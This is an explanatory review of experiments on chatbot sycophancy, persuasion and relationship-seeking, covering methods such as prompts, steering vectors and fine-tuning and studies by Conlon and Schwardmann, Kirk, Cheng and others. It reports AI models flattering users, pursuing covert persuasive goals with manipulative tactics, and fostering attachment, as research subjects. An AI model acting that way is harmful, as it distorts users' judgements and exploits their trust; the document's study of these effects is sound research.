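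To check what this line did, the researchers listed 201 considerations that people might weigh in the thirty tasks, such as how boring it is to count 1s. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read every transcript and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. By these ratings, supporting considerations made up 62.0% of those raised by one chatbot and 77.3% of those raised by the other. Research assistants did the same for 160 of the conversations. They agreed with Claude on 79% of the considerations and with one another on 73%, so the automated ratings seem about as good as human ones.

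Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates imply that the share rose mostly because the chatbot dropped opposing arguments, rather than because it added supporting ones. The chance that it raised any given argument fell from about 26% to 15% for the other side's arguments and rose from about 40% to 45% for the participant's.

That one sentence also made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all thirty tasks, so it changed at least three traits. On the research assistants' nine-point scales, agreement rose by 1.2 points and flattery by 0.7.

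Prompts take little effort and work with almost any chatbot, including the latest commercial ones. But their strength is hard to set, because nobody knows in advance how much more "very supportive" will change a model's behavior than "supportive". The same words can also affect two models differently. After adjusting for people and tasks, the extra sentence in the prompt widened the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.27 SD with GPT-5.2 and 0.08 SD with GPT-4o.

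### The effect of one percentage point

If the added sentence worked by changing the balance of arguments, its effect can be expressed per percentage point. Dividing the difference between the two chatbots' effects on the polarization of choices by the 15.3-point difference in their shares of supporting arguments gives

(−0.033 + 0.216) / 15.3 ≈ 0.012 SD per percentage point.

That almost matches the 0.011 from Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison across tasks. A number like this would help predict the effects of other chatbots. It implies, for instance, that a chat would stop bringing people's choices together once about 80% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user.

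The calculation assumes that the added sentence affected choices only through the share of supporting arguments, which economists call an exclusion restriction. This assumption is doubtful here because the sentence also increased agreement and flattery, and agreement helped predict choices even after Conlon and Schwardmann accounted for the balance of arguments. If a third of the sentence's effect came from agreement, the effect of the share alone would be 0.008 SD per point, and a chatbot would need to be much more one-sided to polarize anyone. The effect might also depend on whether a chatbot raised the share by adding supporting arguments or by leaving out opposing ones.

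The match with 0.011 is weaker support than it looks, because that slope partly reflects the same difference between the two chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated it from 60 points, one for each task with each chatbot. When they measured the balance only in the chatbots' first replies to the standard opening messages, which participants could not influence, the slope was 0.007. The figure of 0.012 is therefore best understood as the combined effect of several changes, expressed per unit of just one of them.

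### Assigning the model a side

A prompt can also tell a model which conclusion to argue for, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they gave Gemini a covert goal. The conclusion then doesn't depend on the user's leaning, so researchers can choose it at random and see whether people move towards it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot that did not. Ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, after the persuasive chats and did not change after the control chats. The standardized effects ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 straight after the chats and from 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later.

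Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing, and did not notice that one was trying to persuade them. This makes it less likely that one chatbot was more persuasive because people liked it more, although a study of 53 people could easily miss a moderate difference in ratings. Equal ratings also don't show that the chatbots gave equally good information. A model that argues for one side will present different facts and reach a different conclusion, so this method is better for measuring a biased adviser's total influence than for isolating the effect of its tone.

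### Steering a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running. If the original activations are *h* and the vector is *v*, the model continues with

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*.

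The multiplier λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the trait, and zero leaves it unchanged.

The simplest way to find a trait's vector is by subtraction. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) prompted models to answer 40 questions in ways that showed either a lot of a trait or very little of it. The vector was the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers. The study then tried the vector at different layers and kept the layer where the trait was strongest while the answers still made sense.

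Since λ can take any value, researchers can change a trait in small steps, but the same value does not always change behaviour by the same amount. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Persona Dosing*, using a related method that learns how to shift the activations. To make one small model score 60 out of 100 on a trait, they needed a strength of 1.22 for "evil", 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making things up. They therefore measured each trait at several strengths and used the results to choose a setting.

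In another test, they aimed for average sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on new questions and got 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across three small models and seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. But each model could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 target levels.

A larger multiplier does not always produce more of the trait. In the experiments in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), raising the multiplier usually strengthened a trait at first and then weakened it, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. A vector may also affect a broader behavior than the trait it is named for. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for five supposedly separate traits, including autonomy and deference, all affected the same tendency to act without asking the user.

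Steering is attractive for experiments with people mainly because participants may find it harder to undo than a prompt. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked a chatbot halfway through a conversation to act like a close friend or more like a tool. Chatbots whose style came from a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. However, this test used steering strengths of ±1.5, while the main experiments used at most ±1.

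Other vectors are less robust. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a system prompt describing an extrovert cancelled the effect of steering. Researchers therefore need to test the vector and strength they plan to use.

Kirk and colleagues also found that steering gave them more control than prompts. Each unit of steering strength raised relationship-seeking scores by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 for equivalent prompts in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. But they steered a third model, Llama, so the gap could come from the models as well as the methods.

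Steering a model requires access to its activations, so outside researchers can steer only models with downloadable weights. These models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the amount of training gives only rough control over the trait.

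Researchers can fine-tune any model with downloadable weights, and some commercial models through the developer's service. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report using OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o. They also put the same instructions for warmth in the system prompts of two models. The side effects were similar to those of fine-tuning but smaller and less consistent.

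| Method | Control over strength | Can users override it? | Which models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence in the prompt | Rough; depends on wording and model | Often, by asking for another style | Nearly all |
| Assigned side | Clear direction, rough strength | Possibly, by asking for the other side | Nearly all, unless safeguards interfere |
| Steering vector | Fine, after calibration | Difficult with some vectors, easy with others | Those with accessible activations |
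| Fine-tuning | Rough; depends on examples and amount of training | Needs testing | Open-weight models and some commercial ones |

### Five strengths over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues used their vector to study what happens when people talk repeatedly to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with them. Such a chatbot might joke, describe feelings, claim to have had experiences or disclose more about itself over time. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other not, and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

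A calibration study with 297 people came first. Participants read and held conversations at different strengths (λ), then rated the chatbot on coherence and on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while coherence showed no significant trend. If the trait had stopped rising at high strengths, as it did in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, any levelling off in people's reactions would have been hard to interpret.

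In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each was randomly assigned one strength. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Everyone earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing the study, so their answers did not affect their pay.

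On 100-point scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They also felt 10.3 points more understood and were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. The engagement advantage fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness about the conversations ending grew over the month. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

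A single session with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of use raised it by 5.8 points. A short experiment would therefore have overestimated the chatbot's lasting appeal and missed some of its other effects. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

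Many of the responses followed a curve as the trait got stronger. Engagement, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. An experiment with only two versions would have missed this. If average liking for a chatbot were 60 at strength 0, 68 at 0.5 and 61 at 1, a researcher who compared only 0 and 1 would conclude that the trait barely matters, while one who compared only 0 and 0.5 might conclude that more of it is always better.

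Averaging over several strengths of a trait can also hide a pattern. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned them no extra money, because their wage was fixed. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking chatbots but also fairly high for the coldest ones. Averaged over all strengths, the rates for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly.

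Five strengths are enough to show that there is a peak, but not exactly where it is. The true maximum could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the curve could have a different shape for another model or vector.

### Ruling out other explanations

A manipulation check should measure the trait in the conversations participants have, along with the traits most likely to change with it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more uncritically agreeable than less sycophantic ones (by 2.17 SD), but also as more obsequious (1.85 SD) and more excited (0.46 SD). Measuring only uncritical agreement would have shown that the manipulation worked, but not that the other two traits had also changed.

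Researchers have to vary a model's traits separately to find out which one matters. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) did this with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept a balanced view, and it either complimented the user or stayed neutral in tone. Adopting the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced trust when the chatbot also complimented the user. An experiment that compared only a flattering, agreeable chatbot with a neutral, balanced one could not have shown this.

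Cheng and colleagues separated sycophancy from a human-like style in a similar way. Sycophancy reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict by about 1.4 to 1.5 points on the rating scale, with or without the human-like style. It raised their desire to use the chatbot again by 0.76 points without that style but by only about 0.2 points with it.

The model's competence should also stay the same, and standard tests can miss a change in it. After Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models for warmth, the models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. But their error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Training on the same conversations in a cold style caused no such rise, so retraining alone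 does not explain the increase. Researchers should therefore test each version on the questions participants will ask, including questions that contain mistakes.

Kirk and colleagues ran 12 standard tests, and most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the ordinary model's at the strengths used in their trials. But sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so participants may have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

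Whether such a side effect is a flaw depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer. If making a chatbot warmer always makes it more sycophantic, users of a warmer chatbot will experience the combined effect of both traits, and an experiment that lets both change measures that effect correctly. But its results would mislead a company that had found a way to add warmth without sycophancy.

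At least one version should also be close to what people already use. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about 65% of the 54 other models they tested, and their more sycophantic version was more sycophantic than all of them. The ordinary version is the better guide to existing products, and the other shows what might happen if companies made those products much more flattering. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models in the same way as their steered ones and found that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a steering strength of 0.28. That is between the unsteered model and the peak, so a modest increase in relationship-seeking could make typical products more engaging and people more attached to them.

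Participants should not know which version they have, because someone who knows that a chatbot was built to flatter her may discount what it tells her. Conlon and Schwardmann told people that the chatbots might differ in conversational style but did not mention sycophancy. Since everyone tried both versions, some may have noticed the flattery anyway. Asking participants at the end to guess what had varied would show how many noticed.

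Finally, the comparison has to fit the decision the results will inform. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs a comparison with using no AI, while a developer deciding whether to change a trait needs a comparison with the ordinary model. Comparing a trait with its opposite makes an effect easier to detect but exaggerates what a developer could achieve by changing the current product. If the effect were linear, moving from −1 to 1 on Kirk and colleagues' scale would have twice the effect of moving from 0, the ordinary model, to 1. Their main comparisons set the positive strengths against the negative ones and left out the ordinary model, so the 6-point difference in sadness is between a warm chatbot and a deliberately cold one.

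## What people say about an AI and what they do

A change to a chatbot can affect people's opinion of it without affecting their decisions. Maier and colleagues measured both in an experiment on charitable giving that compared an AI adviser, a human adviser and no adviser.

### Better ratings but similar donations

In the experiment, 423 people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out each participant's decision if that person won. Before deciding, 144 people discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and 150 discussed it with another participant, while 129 decided without advice. ChatGPT and the human advisers received similar instructions, which did not tell them to favour giving or keeping the money.

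People thought much more highly of the AI:

| Average rating | AI adviser | Human adviser | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Convincing | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Agreed with and reassured me | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |
| Changed my mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | 0.27 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.92 SD means the typical AI adviser seemed more trustworthy than about 82% of the human advisers.

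The transcripts help explain why people preferred the AI. ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the ratings show that people preferred the AI to a stranger on the internet, not to an expert. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had told them so. The main results were the same when the researchers looked only at people who believed it.

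Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. One likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for people when they named a figure. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to.

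Trust in an adviser has little effect on what someone does when the advice is close to what they already planned. Suppose a participant plans to give £30 and her adviser suggests £36. If she moves 30% of the way towards the suggestion, she gives £31.80. If she trusts the adviser enough to move 60% of the way, she gives £33.60, only £1.80 more.

Participants' reports of whether they had changed their minds matched the donations more closely, since the AI's advantage on that question was small. Trust was only weakly correlated with a reported change of mind among people advised by the AI (0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation), compared with 0.42 among people advised by humans.

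### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is stronger than the data allow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, an experiment usually needs a true effect of about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) SD.

With about 140 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 standard deviations or more. Donations had a standard deviation of about £24, so it would probably have missed any effect much smaller than £8.

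People gave £4.60 less with AI advice than without advice. The margin of error runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the result is compatible with no effect or with a fall of a third. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot moved the choices of each leaning group by only about 0.1 SD, which would be £2.40 here. Detecting an average effect of that size would take almost 1,600 people per experimental group.

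Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis that getting AI advice rather than no advice had no effect on donations predicted the data 2.4 times as well as the hypothesis that it had some effect. But the calculation assumed that any effect had an even chance of being larger than 0.71 SD, or about £17. Few people would expect a four-minute chat with a neutral adviser to do that much. The Bayes factor is therefore weak evidence against a small effect.

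The comparison between AI and human advice is more precise because everyone in those two groups stated a provisional amount before the chat. That amount explained about 69% of the variation in final gifts within the groups. Adjusting for it lowers the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect to about £4.40, but the difference between the two groups was still not significant.

People without an adviser never stated a provisional amount, but people in the other groups did. Stating an amount may have made them stick to it, and without provisional amounts from the group with no adviser, the researchers can't tell whether AI advice pushed generous and ungenerous people in opposite directions. Asking everyone for a provisional amount would solve both problems.

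A chatbot can raise donations when that is its goal, as Claude did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT did not have that goal in this study, and it mostly supported what people already wanted to do.

### Intentions to apologize

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects when they studied how sycophantic AI affects people's judgement of their own behaviour. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

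Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed these ratings compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with varied writing style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
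| Imagined dilemma, with varied source label | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect on willingness to repair was about a third as large for real conflicts as for the imagined ones in the first experiment. People know more about their own conflicts and may have made up their minds about them long ago. Also, outsiders had blamed the person asking for advice in all the imagined conflicts.

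Trust and influence can differ, as in two experiments where the source people preferred had no detectably greater influence on them. In the experiment that varied the source labels, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants rated the reply 0.64 points higher for quality and its source 1.09 points higher for moral trustworthiness, but the label made no significant difference to how much sycophancy affected their judgement of the conflict. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred the AI, probably because its advice was longer and better argued than the people's.

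It is unclear how much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from approval and how much from disapproval. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while the other version criticized those actions. The critical version may have persuaded people to apologize who otherwise would not have. The experiments had no group without AI, and they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

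Cheng and colleagues measured intentions because an apology usually happens later, outside the experiment, and involves someone who has not agreed to take part. In their first preprint, they explain that they focused on relatively minor past conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. Paying people to apologize would not solve the problem, because it would mostly show who wanted the money.

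Random assignment removes some of the bias in stated intentions. If everyone exaggerates their willingness to apologize by the same amount, the difference between groups is still correct. But someone whose chatbot has just told her she was wrong also learns which answer looks good on the questionnaire, so she may exaggerate more than someone whose chatbot took her side. That would make sycophancy look more harmful than it is.

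The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of letters contained an apology or an admission of fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Writing an apology is closer to actually apologizing than ticking a box is, but this analysis was exploratory, and in the imagined dilemmas the letter had no real recipient.

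A study of actual apologies would need people with unresolved conflicts, and should include one group that uses an ordinary chatbot and another that uses no AI. Researchers could ask participants a few weeks later whether they had apologized and, with everyone's consent, check with the other person. If 40% of people normally apologize and sycophancy reduces that to 36%, the researchers would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some participants would also drop out before the follow-up, perhaps more from one group than another.

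Researchers could instead create a small conflict during the experiment. One participant could take some of another's earnings, discuss it with a chatbot and then decide whether to give the victim some of her own bonus. The victim would be real, and making amends would cost her money. But the participants would be strangers with no relationship to repair, so the results might not apply to friends or couples.

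### More extreme opinions after a chat

It is also hard to tie payment to political opinions, because there is usually no correct answer and one person's opinion rarely has a measurable consequence. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, therefore asked people to rate their own attitudes. Their three experiments involved 3,285 Americans and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

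Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o and rated their attitude to gun control before and after. The chatbot affirmed one group's views, challenged another's, and had no special instructions for a third. The control group talked about cats and dogs, which took up time without giving them any political arguments.

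Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot did not polarize choices, even though the two studies had very different subjects and outcomes.

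Another experiment varied whether the chatbots gave facts. Attitudes became more extreme with a sycophantic chatbot than with a disagreeable one when both gave facts, but not when they only validated or disagreed with the user. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users' ratings of a chatbot's bias may mostly reflect whether it agreed with them.

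The overconfidence in the title refers partly to how people compared themselves with others. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These ratings show that their self-image improved, but not how accurate it was. To check accuracy for intelligence, researchers could give people a reasoning test and pay them for correctly guessing their rank. Empathy would be harder to test this way because it has no agreed score to compare the guess with.

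### Whether people want more sycophancy

If users prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have a reason to make them. The evidence on whether users do prefer them seems contradictory because the studies made different comparisons.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Sycophantic or disapproving | Stated likelihood of returning, 1 to 7 | 0.61 points higher for the sycophantic version |
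| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic or disagreeable | Preference and choice of chatbot | People favoured the sycophantic version |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or more objective | Satisfaction, five-point scale | 0.64 points higher for the ordinary version |
| Naveed and Fain | More sycophantic or ordinary | Respect, satisfaction and trust | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or ordinary | Choosing the same chatbot again, with a 1% chance of the choice counting | 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version |

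Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these results because they tested versions of a model that were less and more sycophantic than usual. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested the ordinary model without these instructions. Two hundred people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three and trusted it less than the ordinary model, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version higher than the ordinary model.

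The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. On one test, it sided with a user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. It also gave in more easily than the objective version when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Its final answers were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the objective version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. A developer who relied only on user ratings would have rejected the most accurate version.

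However, Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so the objective version may have been less popular because of its tone rather than its disagreement. With only about 50 people per version, they could also have missed a moderate preference for extra sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates are more precise because they come from about 10,000 chats.

In those chats, the more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. About 65% of people chose the same chatbot over a different one for a later conversation. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, with a margin of error from about 3 points lower to almost no difference. People may therefore be indifferent to the extra sycophancy, but they are unlikely to prefer it.

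The question could detect a preference, since people were about 5 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. The paid choice and the unpaid ratings were also in the same direction, so payment is unlikely to explain why the results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues.

These studies suggest that people dislike a chatbot that is much less agreeable than they are used to but don't want one that is more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreeableness users like best. That level could be higher when someone's pride is involved. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly discussed money and probabilities, while Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed whether they had treated someone badly. Repeating the paid choice after a conversation about a personal conflict would show whether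 the topic affects what people choose.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people sought AI advice mainly on decisions where it polarized them most, which would make sycophancy more harmful. When participants could ask to use the AI for the current task instead of a later one, they asked for it more often in complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often in moral ones. They also tended to ask for it in tasks where they later found it useful and enjoyable.

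### Paying for honest ratings

People who rate a chatbot usually gain nothing from being honest. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) designed a study that gives them a reason to be, using a method that economists developed to study hiring. In that method, employers rate invented CVs and then receive real candidates who match their ratings, so an employer who gives a high rating to someone she would not hire gets worse candidates. The new study similarly links participants' ratings to the kind of answers they will get from an AI assistant.

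According to the plan, 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions on English and mathematics or on political and social facts. After each of 30 questions, they see an AI's answer, which may be right or wrong and may agree or disagree with theirs. They estimate how likely the AI's answer is to be right, with a payment for accuracy, and rate the answer from zero to five stars. Half of the participants learn the correct answer before giving the rating, and the rest learn it afterwards.

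The timing matters because people normally think their own answer is right. Someone who chose B may give a high rating to an AI that also chose B only because she thinks B is correct. Once she learns that the answer was C, this explanation no longer applies. If she still prefers an AI that chose B to one that chose D, she probably values agreement itself or finds her own mistake more forgivable than a different one.

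The study also varies how often the AI repeats a participant's mistakes (45% or 25% of the time) while keeping its accuracy on those questions almost constant (44% or 47%). At the end, the researchers measure how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings. They also measure overconfidence by asking people to predict their score on ten final questions and comparing the prediction with their actual score.

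Caprini and colleagues planned to finish collecting data by the end of May 2026, but do not appear to have published results by early December. In their registration, they mention a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 SD, but they don't say whether people preferred agreement. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are also running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy.

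### Feelings, dependence and changes of mind

Researchers can use payment to reward honest answers only if they can check the answers or attach consequences to them. They can do neither when they ask how supported someone feels, yet that feeling may be the effect they most want to know about. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, but over time it made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding.

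Self-reports can also detect changes that are too small to alter a choice. If a chatbot lowers someone's confidence in a quiz answer from 90% to 60%, that answer is still her best choice, so her earnings don't reflect the change. Her lower confidence could nonetheless affect later decisions, such as whether to look for more evidence. Similarly, if she always donates half, the size of her donation may not reflect a change in her views.

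Measures of what people say and what they do are most useful together. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people grew more confident without getting closer to the answer, a pattern that could be seen only by using both the confidence ratings and the success rate.

Researchers can sometimes observe dependence through what people give up for a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues, for example, recorded who spent unpaid time saying goodbye to theirs. Researchers could also use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to go without their chatbot for a week. A high price would show that they expected to miss the chatbot, but not whether it was good for them.

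## Simulated people and tests of the model alone

Experiments with people take time and money, and by the time the results come out, a newer model may have replaced the one tested. Model-only tests and simulated users are faster, but a model-only test may measure something that doesn't affect people, and a simulated user may not behave like a real one.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Developers may not be able to estimate a model's influence by counting the manipulative tactics in its replies. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy chats, telling Gemini to use such tactics more than tripled the share of replies that contained them, but barely changed people's opinions or donations.

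People were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action Gemini promoted when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people and institutions around them, such as the news media. Simply counting these tactics treats them all as equally persuasive.

These associations don't prove that appeals to guilt backfire. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. They also made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. Randomly assigning the model one tactic per chat would be a better test. But a developer who wants a quick screening score needs one that correlates with the outcome, whatever the cause, and the tactic count didn't.

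### The same model alone and in conversation

A model may also behave differently when it has a user to respond to. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the whole £97 prize to charity all 20 times they asked it directly, whether it played the participant or the adviser. In live chats, it named an amount 64% of the time, and the average was £36.70.

Suppose a participant plans to give £30 and moves 30% of the way towards her adviser's suggestion. Someone who knew only ChatGPT's direct answers would predict a gift of £50.10, but with the average suggestion from the live chats she would give £32.

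Human advisers suggested almost the same amount as ChatGPT did in the chats. Maier and colleagues point out that these advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so similar views are unsurprising, but they think ChatGPT reached a similar figure by accommodating the user. ChatGPT had no user to accommodate when it was asked directly, so the test might have predicted its advice better if the question had included a user's plan, such as giving £30.

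### Sixty messages and 54 models

Conlon and Schwardmann did include the user's inclination in their 60 standard messages, which covered thirty tasks with one message for each way the user might lean. They scored the chatbots' first replies by the share of arguments that supported the user's inclination. Where that score was higher, the chats did less to bring people's choices together.

This test probably worked because it closely resembled the experiment. Participants usually sent the standard message unedited, so the researchers scored replies much like the ones participants read. They also counted arguments, which predicted choices better than the chatbot's tone did. Finally, they compared average effects across tasks, which are easier to predict than whether one person will change her mind.

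First replies still exaggerated the difference between the two chatbots compared with full chats, perhaps because participants' later messages drew out other arguments. The ordinary chatbot was 23 points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning in first replies, and 29 points more likely over full chats. For the more sycophantic version, the figure was 66 points in first replies and 59 over full chats.

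Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same messages, with the same system prompt, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments on average. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, possibly by chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, which did not polarize choices. The researchers concluded that existing models are probably not sycophantic enough to polarize choices in tasks like these.

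That conclusion assumes that two models with the same score have the same effect on people. The human data came from only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the sentence that made them more sycophantic affected choices over three times as much with GPT-5.2 as with GPT-4o. Unless that sentence also changed GPT-5.2's arguments three times as much, the relationship between score and effect differs even between these two models. A model might also raise few opposing arguments but choose ones that the user had not considered.

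Another weakness of the scoring is that it counts a reply with no argument for either side as 50% supportive. Such replies made up about 24% of the replies from all these models. If a model gave no arguments in 24% of its replies, and its arguments in the rest were 65% supportive, its score would be about 61%. It would look more balanced than a model with the same bias that always gave arguments, even though a reply without arguments gives the user no reason to reconsider.

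### Conversations with a simulated person

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini try to persuade another language model, which played the participant. They gave this simulated participant one of four descriptions, combining high or low knowledge of the topic with high or low resistance to advice. The table compares how often Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic.

| Gemini's instructions | Real participants | Simulated participants |
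|---|---|---|
| Pursue a covert goal with manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The simulation ranked the two persuasive prompts correctly, but its rate of tactics was more than double the rate with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation from real ones. They also note that they could prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real person would read its replies, so different prompts may explain part of the gap.

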